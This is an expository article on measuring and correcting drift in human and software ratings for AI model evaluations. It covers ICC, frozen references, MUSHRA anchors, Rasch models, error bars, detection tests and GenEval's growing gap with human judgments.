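For ratings on a scale, a common measure of test–retest reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences, as opposed to changes between rounds. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, recommend a version called absolute agreement, which also counts a shift by the whole group as a lack of reliability.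 For two rounds and *n* raters, each with one item, it is

ICC = (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + *E* + (2/*n*) × (*T* − *E*))

- *B* is twice the variance of the raters' two-round averages
- *E* is half the variance of their changes between rounds
- *T* is *n*/2 times the square of the average change.

In this made-up example, five raters each score one saved picture from 0 to 10 and score it again a month later. The last two columns are alternative second rounds:

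| Rater | First round | Second round if all become milder | Second round if scores scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Average change | | +2 | 0 |
| ICC | | 0.71 | 0.65 |

When all the raters become milder, *B* is 10, *E* is 0 and *T* is 10, so the ICC is 10 / (10 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.71. The ICC is almost as high when the scores scatter but the average stays the same, so it can't show on its own whether raters have drifted. A tester should also report the average change, or a second version of the ICC, called consistency, which ignores a shift shared by the whole group. Consistency is 1.00 for the milder raters and 0.60 for the scattered scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of a systematic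 shift.

*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* quotes a common guideline that an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and above 0.9 is excellent. These labels are only a rough guide because the ICC, like Krippendorff's alpha, falls when the items are similar, even if the raters are just as careful.

### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

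Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used the ICC to study judgements of research ideas. They asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate seven ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system, and the seventh, which was the same in both rounds, came from a published paper in the researcher's field. All the ideas had the same format, and the researchers did not know that one idea would be repeated.

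The ICC for the unchanged idea's overall quality was 0.59 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.76), which is moderate. The average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so the researchers may have become more lenient, but the rise was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to +1.01, p = 0.121). The p-value ranged from 0.036 to 0.226 depending on which unusual raters the analysis left out, and only one of the eight versions was significant at the 0.05 level.

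Such a shift is hard to detect because individual scores are noisy. A single researcher's score had a standard error of measurement of 1.585 points, so the change between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.585 × √2, or 2.24 points. One researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points (1.96 × 2.24) for the change to be unlikely to be noise. The average change across 63 researchers has a standard error of 2.24/√63, or 0.28 points. Zhang and colleagues would have needed about 200 researchers to detect a true shift of 0.44 points four times out of five.

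The idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the time of day, the number of days between rounds and the researcher's seniority did not explain the changes. Growing familiarity with the survey remains a possible explanation. When a separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, their scores rose by only 0.13 points, but the interval runs from −0.24 to +0.51, so it doesn't rule out a rise of 0.44.

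### An improvement that disappeared after correction

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve how the AI ideas were selected. The system had generated 100 ideas for each researcher. For the first round, a software judge selected six of them using weights the team had chosen. The team then adjusted the judge to match the first-round ratings and used it to select six ideas from the same 100 for the second round.

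Researchers scored the second set of AI ideas 0.29 points higher than the first, but they also scored the unchanged idea 0.44 points higher the second time. Most evaluations would report the 0.29-point rise as progress. Zhang and colleagues instead subtracted the change in each researcher's score for the unchanged idea from the change in the same researcher's scores for the AI ideas. After this adjustment, the average change was −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.45.

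They conclude that the improvement disappeared once they corrected for drift. The interval is too wide to support this conclusion, because it also includes a true gain of 0.29 points. Correcting with a single noisy item removes some bias but adds a lot of uncertainty.

The correction also assumes that the researchers became more lenient towards the AI ideas by the same amount, which the published averages give some reason to doubt. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, and Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.57 points when they left those out. The scores for the repeated AI ideas must then have changed by about (6 × 0.29 − 3.22 × 0.57) / 2.78, or −0.03 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the amount of overlap was unrelated to the gain. But if the researchers' scores for unchanged AI ideas hardly moved, a correction of 0.44 points was too large,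 and some of the improvement may have been real.

Arena's voters became harsher over months in which chatbots improved quickly, while the Duke researchers may have become slightly milder over about three weeks, though that shift may be chance. The two results are compatible, because adaptation-level theory could account for both. The AI ideas scored well below the human-written ones, so after reading six AI ideas a researcher might have a lower standard and like the human idea more the second time. However, a theory that allows a shift in either direction is hard to test without a record of what people have seen.

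### Changes in what raters reward

Raters can also change which qualities they reward. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly each of eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, influenced the overall score, and found no significant change between the rounds.

The weight raters give to different qualities may change more over longer periods. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, analysed 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2025. In 2018, papers with more long, general-purpose words in their abstracts tended to get higher scores. By 2025 this advantage had disappeared. Writers can now use chatbots to produce elaborate prose with almost no work, so reviewers may have stopped treating it as a sign of effort or ability.

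But the papers had also changed. To separate the two effects, Zheng used AI reviews of the same papers. One family of models had written these reviews in early 2025 from a single prompt. If long words had become more common in weak papers, their weight in the AI reviews should also have fallen.

| Reviewers | Weight on long general words, 2018 | Weight in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.142 | −0.015 |
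| AI models, all reviews from early 2025 | +0.080 | +0.082 |

A weight of 0.142 means that an abstract one standard deviation above average in its use of such words scored 0.142 standard deviations higher, other measured features being equal. The human weight had fallen to 0.018 by 2020, then rose to 0.080 in 2022 before falling again. The reviewers in Zheng's comparison also differed from year to year, so the conference's standard may have changed because new people joined. Some of the later "human" reviews probably included AI-written text.

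### Old and new labels in training

Developers also train models on labels from human raters, and a change in the raters' standards changes what the labels mean. Chen and colleagues point out that a voter in 2024 would be more likely to reject an answer that a similar voter accepted in 2023. A company that combines "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from both years therefore mixes two standards. Labels that record only which of two answers is better should be less affected, since the stronger model's share of the wins was steady in 2024.

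Inconsistent raters can also change the labels, even if their standards don't shift over time. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated similar prompts inconsistently also tended to consider prompts less harmful. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers leave open whether excluding these raters would produce a better model.

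Chen and colleagues did not measure the effect of mixed labels on training either, and do not recommend always correcting for drift. A company that wants to satisfy current users may prefer recent, stricter labels. But if it wants to train successive models towards the same target, it has to account for the date of each label.

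## Methods for keeping human ratings consistent

The date of a label is useful only if testers measure how much raters' standards change between rounds. They have to plan this measurement before the first round, because they can't go back and question last year's raters. Early choices of question, answer format and raters also affect how consistent the ratings will be.

### Wording the question and the labels

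Raters will interpret a score of 4 differently if its meaning isn't clear. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) tested two rating forms on 200 images, half real and half generated by Stable Diffusion. Both forms used a 1-to-5 scale. One had general questions and labels. The other asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and used more exact labels for how well the image matched its caption, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies".

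| Question | Krippendorff's alpha, general wording | Alpha, precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Quality or realism | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Match with the caption | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Agreement more than doubled but was still low. Some of the gain on the first question may have come from making it narrower, since "Does this look real?" depends less on taste than "How good is this?" New wording can also change the average rating, so a tester who improves the form partway through a series should use both versions for one round.

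### Matching the answer format to the quality

A single score may be the wrong format for a fault that affects only part of a picture. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova et al., May 2026) compared several rating formats. Six raters with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged pictures from three generators, using 30 prompts for each kind of quality. For visual flaws, they scored each picture from 1 to 5 and also marked the flawed regions with a digital brush. The brush score was the share of pixels they marked.

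| Quality | Answer format | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | One score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Visual flaws | Brush | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Lettering | Yes or no | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Lettering | One graded score | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Lettering | A verdict on each word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | Yes, no or unsure | 0.47 | 0.25–0.68 |
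| Landmarks, styles, named things | Graded score, with reference pictures | 0.64 | 0.54–0.72 |

The brush improved agreement, but the wide interval leaves the size of the improvement uncertain. Its lower end, 0.56, is only slightly above the upper end of the single score's interval. Eldesokey and colleagues also report that the share of pictures with extreme disagreement fell from 62% to zero. This figure exaggerates the benefit because they defined extreme disagreement as a gap of at least 40% of the scale, which for the brush means 40% of the picture's area. When they later used the brush on four models, raters marked 0.5% of the pixels or less on average.

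Area is also a poor measure of how much a flaw matters. A sixth finger that covers 0.3% of a portrait might spoil it more than a smeared sky that covers 20%. Asking raters how serious each marked flaw is would help, but they would still have trouble using the brush to mark something that is missing, such as an arm.

For lettering, raters judged each expected word and also marked any extra text between the words:

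score = (correct words − places with extra text) / expected words

The score cannot fall below zero. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the picture shows "OPEN 24 24 HOURS", the score is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. If raters were asked a yes-or-no question instead, they would give this sign the same answer as one covered in gibberish.

Reference pictures helped raters who didn't know the landmark or style. With three reference pictures beside a yes-or-no question, the share of "unsure" answers fell from 63% to 2.5%. The improvement in alpha is less certain because the intervals overlap.

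All these gains were on questions that have something close to a right answer. Eldesokey and colleagues kept the ordinary 1-to-5 scale for rating beauty.

### Choosing and training raters

Recruitment can change a score even more than it changes agreement. Otani and colleagues published the same kind of task on Amazon Mechanical Turk with four different entry requirements, all on the same day:

| Requirement | Alpha for realism | Median time | Realism score, Stable Diffusion | Realism score, real images |
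|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record of approved work | 0.11 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Also in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Also passed a short test | 0.37 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Amazon's "Master" status instead | 0.53 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The least selective group worked fastest and agreed least, which suggests that many of its members were careless. It also scored the generated images 1.16 points higher than the "Masters" did. If a benchmark switched from the least selective group to the "Masters" between two years, its scores would fall sharply even if the generator had not changed.

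Training lets raters discover misunderstandings before their scores count. For *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2025), Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues held demonstration calls for listeners in India and had them rate five practice clips and ask questions before rating 100 test clips. The study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. Training can also create expectations. It apparently led listeners in the ODAQ audio study to expect deliberately poor clips. A repeated test should use the same practice items each time, because new ones could teach raters a new standard.

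### Frozen references

Good questions and careful raters reduce scatter, but the whole panel can still become stricter. Frozen references can reveal such a shift. In a basic version, the tester would:

1. save about 30 outputs from the first round, ranging from poor to excellent
2. mix these files with the new outputs in each later round, without telling raters which they are
3. subtract the saved outputs' later average from their original average
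4. add the difference to the other scores from the later round.

Suppose that the frozen outputs average 3.9 in the first round and 3.5 in the second:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen outputs | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| New model | about 4.4 (estimated) | 4.0 |

The files have not changed, so the 0.4-point fall came from the raters or the test conditions. The new model's 4.0 equals about 4.0 + 0.4 = 4.4 on the first round's scale. Without the correction, the new model would seem only 0.1 points better than the frozen outputs, even though raters who saw both put it 0.5 points ahead.

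The second-round ratings are enough to show that 0.5-point lead. The correction is most useful for comparisons with models rated only in the first round. If a rival scored 4.2 in that round and has since been withdrawn, the correction puts the new model 0.2 points above it instead of 0.2 below.

One frozen output is rarely enough to estimate the common shift in scores, as the study of research ideas at Duke showed. If the shifts in average score vary between frozen outputs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, an estimate from one output has a standard error of 0.6 points. Averaging the shifts of thirty outputs reduces this to 0.6/√30, or about 0.11 points.

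Including both weak and strong outputs lets the tester check whether the shift is the same along the whole scale. If scores for the weak outputs fell by 0.1 points and scores for the strong ones by 0.7, adding 0.4 to every score would be wrong. The tester would need to correct for spread, as when linking two editions of a prompt set.

Frozen outputs can also go out of fashion. If people tire of the glossy look of 2025 pictures, the frozen ones will lose points for a reason that doesn't apply to new pictures in another style, and a correction based on them will be too large. Returning raters may also recognise the files. Replacing a few references at a time, and having raters score the old and new ones together for at least one round, limits both problems and keeps scores comparable between rounds.

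The Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis contest, used a related method. *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) describes three earlier systems that the organisers included as benchmarks. One was configured like a 2005 entry, another was configured very similarly to a 2006 entry, and the third was a system from 2007. All three synthesised the new test sentences, so the organisers reused the technology rather than old recordings.

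King and Karaiskos thought that a system's rank relative to these benchmarks might be comparable from year to year, but advised against comparing absolute scores. When one team asked to withdraw after the listening test, the organisers removed its name but kept its results, because its voice had influenced the other scores. They also had teams synthesise the complete test sets from 2007 and 2008, and kept the recordings as a stock of frozen outputs for future experiments.

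### MUSHRA's references and anchors

The listening test MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor) includes reference items on every page. The listener hears several versions of the same clip and rates each from 0 to 100. Three of the items have special roles:

- the labelled reference is a high-quality recording, which shows what the best version sounds like
- the hidden reference is an unlabelled copy of that recording, which shows whether the listener recognises it
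- the anchor is a deliberately degraded version, usually muffled, which gives listeners a fixed example of lower quality.

Under the standard rules, testers exclude anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the clips. This rule makes sense for codecs, which can at best reproduce the original. But a synthetic voice can sound better than the recording, and the rule may exclude listeners who notice this.

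Varadhan and colleagues found that the labelled reference made good synthetic voices score too low. They ran the usual test, a version without the label, and a direct comparison on a scale from −3 (recording much better) to +3 (synthetic voice much better):

| | Hindi, best system | Tamil, best system |
|---|---|---|
| Recording's lead in the usual test | 16.5 points | 13.8 points |
| Recording's lead without the label | 7.6 points | 2.1 points |
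| Direct comparison | −0.10 | +0.24 |

Listeners slightly preferred the synthetic Tamil voice to the reference recording, yet the synthetic voice scored almost 14 points lower in the usual test. The researchers think listeners were rating how closely each voice matched the reference instead of how natural it sounded. The test also includes a muffled recording as an anchor, which is meant to score low. In Hindi, the anchor scored 70.8, higher than all three synthetic voices, probably because it kept the speaker's natural rhythm and intonation.

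MUSHRA's hidden reference is also a poor detector of rater drift. Listeners who know what the best version sounds like will tend to score its hidden copy near the top even if they have become stricter about everything else. Re-rating the same mid-scale outputs over time would detect drift better.

In another version, 20 listeners per language used a scoresheet to count faults such as mispronounced or skipped words and to rate liveliness, voice quality and rhythm. A formula combined their answers into a score. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. In Tamil, it fell from about 19 to 8 while the gap between StyleTTS2 and FastSpeech 2 stayed at about 6.4 points, so the scores did not simply bunch together. But the formula used the same weights for every listener, which guarantees some of the agreement. Listeners could revise their answers if the result seemed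 wrong, and did so in only 1.3% of cases.

### Hidden repeats and attention checks

A hidden repeat is an output that the same person rates twice without being told. Comparing the two scores separates a rater's inconsistency from differences between raters. Half the squared difference between the scores, averaged across repeats, estimates the variance of a single rating's error.

Suppose raters' scores for the same picture have a variance of 1.0, and the two scores one rater gives a repeated picture have an average squared difference of 0.8. Random error then accounts for 0.4 of the variance. The remaining 0.6 comes from lasting differences in strictness or taste, which more careful rating would not remove. The repeats should be far apart in the session, because a rater who remembers the first score will seem more consistent than they are.

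When Varadhan and colleagues entered the same Hindi system twice in one test, its average scores were 68.99 and 68.47. This shows the panel's average was stable, but individual listeners could still have given inconsistent scores that cancelled out.

An attention check has an answer that any attentive person should get right, such as a recorded instruction to choose 2. Suppose a session has four checks with five possible answers each, random clickers guess, and careful raters slip on 5% of the checks:

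| Rule | Random clickers who pass | Careful raters who fail |
|---|---|---|
| All four correct | 0.2% | 19% |
| At least three correct | 2.7% | 1.4% |

The stricter rule would exclude almost one in five careful raters. Testers should choose the rule before they see the results and use the same one every year, because excluding raters can change the scores. When Varadhan and colleagues tightened MUSHRA's exclusion rule, the recording's score rose and the synthetic voices' scores fell, though the ranking stayed the same.

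### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

A common correction is to standardize each rater's scores:

standardized score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings corrects for differences in strictness. If a strict rater gives three pictures 1, 2 and 3 and a lenient rater gives them 3, 4 and 5, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. This works well when everyone rates the same outputs, but if one rater received better pictures, subtracting the averages would remove a real difference in quality. Otani and colleagues point this out, so they also compared each rating with the average for the same image. Fewer raters then had extreme averages, so some of the apparent differences in strictness had come from the images they received.

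Standardizing each round separately would also hide any progress, because every rater's average would be zero in both 2025 and 2026, however much the pictures had improved. To compare rounds, the tester can instead subtract each rater's average score for the frozen references, which are the same in both rounds.

A more flexible method is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to labels for hate speech. For picture ratings, it can be written as

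log(chance of score *k* / chance of score *k* − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for *k*

Severity is how strict the rater is. Difficulty describes the question, since a picture may find it easier to score well on realism than on originality, and the threshold describes how hard it is to move up to each score. Suppose a picture's quality is 1.0, the difficulty is 0 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5:

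| Rater | Severity | Right-hand side | Chance of a 4, if the choice is between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Strict | 1.0 | −0.5 | 38% |

A program estimates all the terms together from the ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a version of the model to summaries, with a separate difficulty for each criterion.

Raters must be linked by shared items, either directly or through other raters. If one person rates only model A and another rates only model B, the program can't separate the quality of the models from the leniency of the raters. In the hate-speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol used, 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments, and 70 of those comments have more than 200 ratings each. A benchmark could create the same kind of overlap by giving every rater the same ten frozen outputs.

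Simple versions of the many-facet Rasch model assume that a rater's severity doesn't change. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common versions for ignoring the order in which people rate things, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that severity can drift and needs monitoring. A tester can re-estimate each rater's severity in each round if something else stays fixed. Sachdeva and Boudol did something similar when they fixed the comments' scores at values from human ratings and then estimated the severity of nine AI models. With frozen outputs, the tester could fix the outputs' quality at the 2025 values and estimate the severity of the 2026 raters.

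The basic model gives each rater a single severity number, so it treats a strict rater as equally strict about everything. That number can't describe the taste of a rater who is harsh only about watercolours.

### How many raters a score needs

Averaging over more people reduces the random error that remains. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability *r* of a single rater's scores:

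reliability of the average of *k* raters = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

| Raters | Reliability if *r* = 0.4 | Reliability if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 27 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Going from one rater to three improves reliability more than going from ten to 27. A panel that was once large enough may become too small, because *r*, like alpha, falls as models converge in quality. If *r* drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the tester needs 27 raters to match the reliability that ten used to provide (last column). The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors.

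For listening tests, Wester and colleagues recommended at least 30 listeners and 150 judgments for each mean opinion score, and considerably more for online volunteers. Too few ratings can also make image tests unreliable. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 13 real and 13 generated images, then drew small random samples of those ratings. In some samples, the generated images scored higher than the real ones for matching their captions, contrary to the full set of ratings.

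### Error bars when one person gives many ratings

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that ratings are independent. If one person gives fifty ratings, those ratings aren't independent, because a strict listener lowers all fifty. Camp, Kenter and colleagues measured this effect in *MOS vs. AB* (2023) by repeating 113 of Google's listening tests. Most of the tests had about 1,000 clips, and all had one rating per clip.

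| | MOS tests | Pairwise tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between original and repeat | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Difference predicted by the usual formula | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Difference predicted when listeners are treated as groups | 0.069 | 0.045 |

The usual error bars were too small by a factor of about 2.8 for mean opinion scores (MOS) and 1.7 for pairwise tests. A tester who relied on them would often report progress when only the listeners had changed.

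To see why, suppose that 20 people give 50 ratings each, and that the correlation between two ratings by the same person is 0.2. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

The 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 93 independent ones (1,000 / 10.8), so the error bar should be 3.3 times as wide as it would be if all the ratings were independent. If 100 people gave ten ratings each, the ratings would be equivalent to about 357 independent ones (1,000 / 2.8). Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than asking the same people to rate more.

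Camp and colleagues obtained realistic error bars with cluster bootstrapping. A program draws listeners at random from the original group, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and averages all of their ratings. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

The repeated tests also give some reassurance about absolute ratings, because the listeners' standard stayed nearly constant when the set-up was the same and the tests were only a few months to a year apart. Scores changed by an average of only 0.015 points (95% interval −0.006 to +0.036) between the original tests, which ran from September 2021 to September 2022, and the repeats in late 2022. Direct comparisons were still more reliable for comparing two systems. Their results had a correlation of 0.975 with the repeats, compared with 0.835 for differences between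 separate MOS tests.

### Replacing opinion with a detection test

Testers can avoid some of these problems by asking a question that has a correct answer. In *HYPE*, raters see 50 real and 50 generated images, one at a time, and judge whether each is real. The score is the share of all 100 images they get wrong. A score of 50% means raters can't tell the two kinds apart, and a higher score means the generated images look more real than the real ones.

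Because each answer was right or wrong, the researchers could pay raters a two-cent bonus for every correct one and screen out people who were poor at the task. To qualify, raters had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fake ones in a separate test. Thirty raters then judged each model, taking about ten minutes each, at a total cost of $60 per model. Another version measured the shortest exposure at which people could still spot the fakes, by showing images for less time after correct answers and more time after mistakes.

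The 2019 results already showed both the strength of the method and its limit:

| Generator and images | Score |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, small faces | 3.8% |
| BEGAN, small faces | 10.0% |
| ProGAN, small faces | 40.3% |
| StyleGAN, small faces | 50.7% |
| StyleGAN, large faces | 27.6% |

The test clearly separated the four generators of small faces (64 pixels wide), but StyleGAN had already reached 50%, which left little room to measure later progress. On faces 1,024 pixels wide, where raters could see more detail, StyleGAN's images were much easier to identify as fake.

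Scores in later studies depend heavily on which images the tester chooses. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão showed 165 people real photographs and Midjourney portraits, and the participants told them apart correctly 54% of the time. Pavão had picked the most realistic of several attempts for each Midjourney portrait. In the human data used by *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people correctly identified about 85% of both the real portraits and the AI ones. On HYPE's scale, which is the percentage of wrong judgments, these results are about 46% and 15%.

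Raters may also learn to spot the typical faults of current generators, which would lower an unchanged model's score. If a qualifying test uses fakes from the newest models, only unusually sharp-eyed people will pass, and the benchmark will also understate progress.

*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to speech by measuring how often listeners took a synthetic voice for a human one. In one set, listeners recognised real recordings as human only 71% of the time, which made that a more sensible target than 100%. Two commercial systems reached about that level. The open system XTTS scored higher than the human recordings in a MUSHRA test (76.6 against 74.8) but passed for human only 42% of the time. The two tests measure different things, so a system can improve on one without improving on the other.

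A listener's general tendency to answer "human" also affects this rate. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by playing listeners a real clip and a synthetic clip of the same words and asking which is real, so guessing is correct 50% of the time.

Detection tests measure only realism, not whether a picture is beautiful or follows its prompt. They make little sense for a design or a fantasy scene that nobody expects to look real.

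### What to publish with the scores

Later testers can repeat a measurement only if they know how the first one worked. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation and found that 20 used human raters. Only four of these stated how many ratings each image received, and none reported agreement between raters. The researchers proposed a template that covers:

- the number of prompts, ratings per item and different raters
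- the models, the criteria and the type of scale
- the platform, entry requirements and pay
- the instructions and a picture of the rating page
- agreement between raters.

A benchmark that runs for years should also publish the dates of the ratings, the frozen files and the rules for excluding raters. Individual ratings with anonymous rater numbers are more useful than averages, because later researchers can use them to recalculate the error bars or estimate each rater's severity.

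### Shared bias and forced agreement

None of these methods guarantees that consistent ratings are right. If listeners mistake loudness for quality in both rounds, their ratings of hidden repeats will match and the scores of the frozen references will stay the same. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI models agreed well about whether comments called for violence, with an alpha of 0.758, but the estimated thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order. The answers therefore did not work as five distinct steps, which could not be seen from the alpha.

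Efforts to increase agreement can also remove real differences in taste. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings per image and found that the scores for some images had several peaks. They suggested that an average might not be enough. A tester who treats every dissenting rater as careless would lose this information. If six people give a bold poster a 5 and four give it a 2, the average is 3.8. Excluding the four produces perfect agreement and an average of 5.0, although 40% of the panel disliked the poster.

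Hidden repeats, in which raters score the same item twice without being told, are a fairer way to decide which raters to keep than checking whether they agree with the majority. Suppose four raters give a poster a 2 and most others score it differently. If the four give it a 2 again a week later, they are probably reliable raters with a different taste, and their scores should be kept. If their second scores are scattered between 1 and 5, the tester can exclude them for inconsistency.

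## Software judges in place of human raters

Hidden repeats, frozen references and attention checks all take raters' time, which a tester has to pay for in every round. A software judge could make most of this work unnecessary. A tester who saves the program and its settings can apply the same standard in 2030 as in 2026, and can score old and new outputs together even if the old model is no longer available.

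Software judges are also cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five AI models from 2026 choose the better of two answers, which cost $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 choices. They also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost $0.02 to $0.20 per 1,000 choices. But even a judge with a constant standard can misrepresent progress if its verdicts are often wrong.

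### Three types of software judge

| Type | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Finds the objects in a picture and checks their number, colour and position by fixed rules | Can't assess beauty |
| Preference-trained scorer | Predicts how much people would like a picture, using a record of earlier human choices | Reproduces the tastes in that record |
| General AI model | Answers questions about an output or grades it against a rubric | Verdicts depend on the wording of the question |

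General AI models rated Willison's and Castillo's pelicans. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained two small judges on the verdicts of a much larger AI model, without any human ratings. Across 11 test collections, these judges agreed with people better overall than existing ones, although they may have copied some of the larger model's mistakes. Marjit and colleagues also point out that detectors often fail on artistic styles that were rare in their training data, which could be a problem for a lighthouse in watercolour.

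Elfatairy and colleagues compared the three types on their 600 images, whose prompts included requests such as "a non-wooden bench". They measured how well each judge agreed with the majority of three human raters:

| Judge | Kappa | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors with fixed rules | 0.72 | 6.3 GB |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question per requirement | 0.74 | 62.8 GB |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question about the whole prompt | 0.48 | 62.8 GB |

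The detectors did almost as well as a far larger AI model, though the comparison may slightly favour the detectors because the researchers had set some of their thresholds on 140 of the same images. Preference-trained scorers don't give yes-or-no verdicts, so the researchers compared rankings. The best of these scorers had a rank correlation of 0.28 with people's verdicts, against 0.65 for the detectors. These scorers predict what people like, so they are a poor choice for checking details such as whether a bench is wooden.

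Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the researchers asked "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?", kappa fell by 0.01 to 0.19 for all eight question-answering models. A tester who wants a constant standard therefore has to keep both the model and the questions fixed.

### GenEval's growing gap with human ratings

*GenEval* (2023) introduced a template-based image test that became one of the most widely used. It has 553 prompts, such as "a photo of three apples". One program finds the objects, another identifies their colours, and fixed rules compare their positions. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software's verdicts matched people's on 83% of images when the test came out.

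Kamath and colleagues then checked whether the software still agreed with people. They collected 23,226 human verdicts on pictures from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, with three people judging each picture. The last column of the table shows what GenEval would have reported if its software had always been wrong about 17% of pictures, as it was at the start:

| Generator | Human score | GenEval's score | Expected with a constant 17% error |
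|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 45.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 66.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 78.4 |

Between the first and last rows, the human score rose by 50.6 points but GenEval's rose by only 30.6, so the software missed about two-fifths of the improvement. It also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, although Gemini had the highest human score. The 17.7-point gap between Gemini's two scores is much larger than the 2- to 3-point gains researchers often reported on this test. When the generators received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, Gemini's human score reached 96.7, which shows that the test was saturated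 and that the software's lower scores had hidden it.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the pictures, which no longer resemble those on which the detector was trained. But the gap would have grown even if the software's error rate had stayed the same. Suppose it wrongly fails a share *e* of the correct pictures and wrongly passes the same share of the incorrect ones. If a share *c* of the pictures is correct, then

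reported score = *c* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*) × *e*

About half of a weak generator's pictures are wrong, so the software's false passes roughly cancel out its false failures. A strong generator produces few wrong pictures for the software to pass by mistake, so most of the software's errors are false failures. Even a perfect generator would score only 83 if the software's error rate, *e*, were 17%.

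With this constant error rate, the formula comes within four points of GenEval's actual score for all eight generators. The estimate is rough because it assumes both kinds of error are equally common, and because the original 83% came from a slightly different set of image sources. Still, much of the gap could come from the same error rate having a larger effect on the score as generators improved. A check on Stable Diffusion 2.1 would have revealed little of this problem, because GenEval's average score for that model was nearly right.

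An audit from May 2026 also suggests that GenEval's software rejects many correct pictures. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a method that checks a picture against its prompt and then edits or redraws it. GenEval's software rejected 227 of the method's pictures. The researchers had the AI model GPT-5.5 check these, and it judged that 190 of them (84%) met the prompt. Accepting those verdicts would raise the method's GenEval score from 90% to about 98%.

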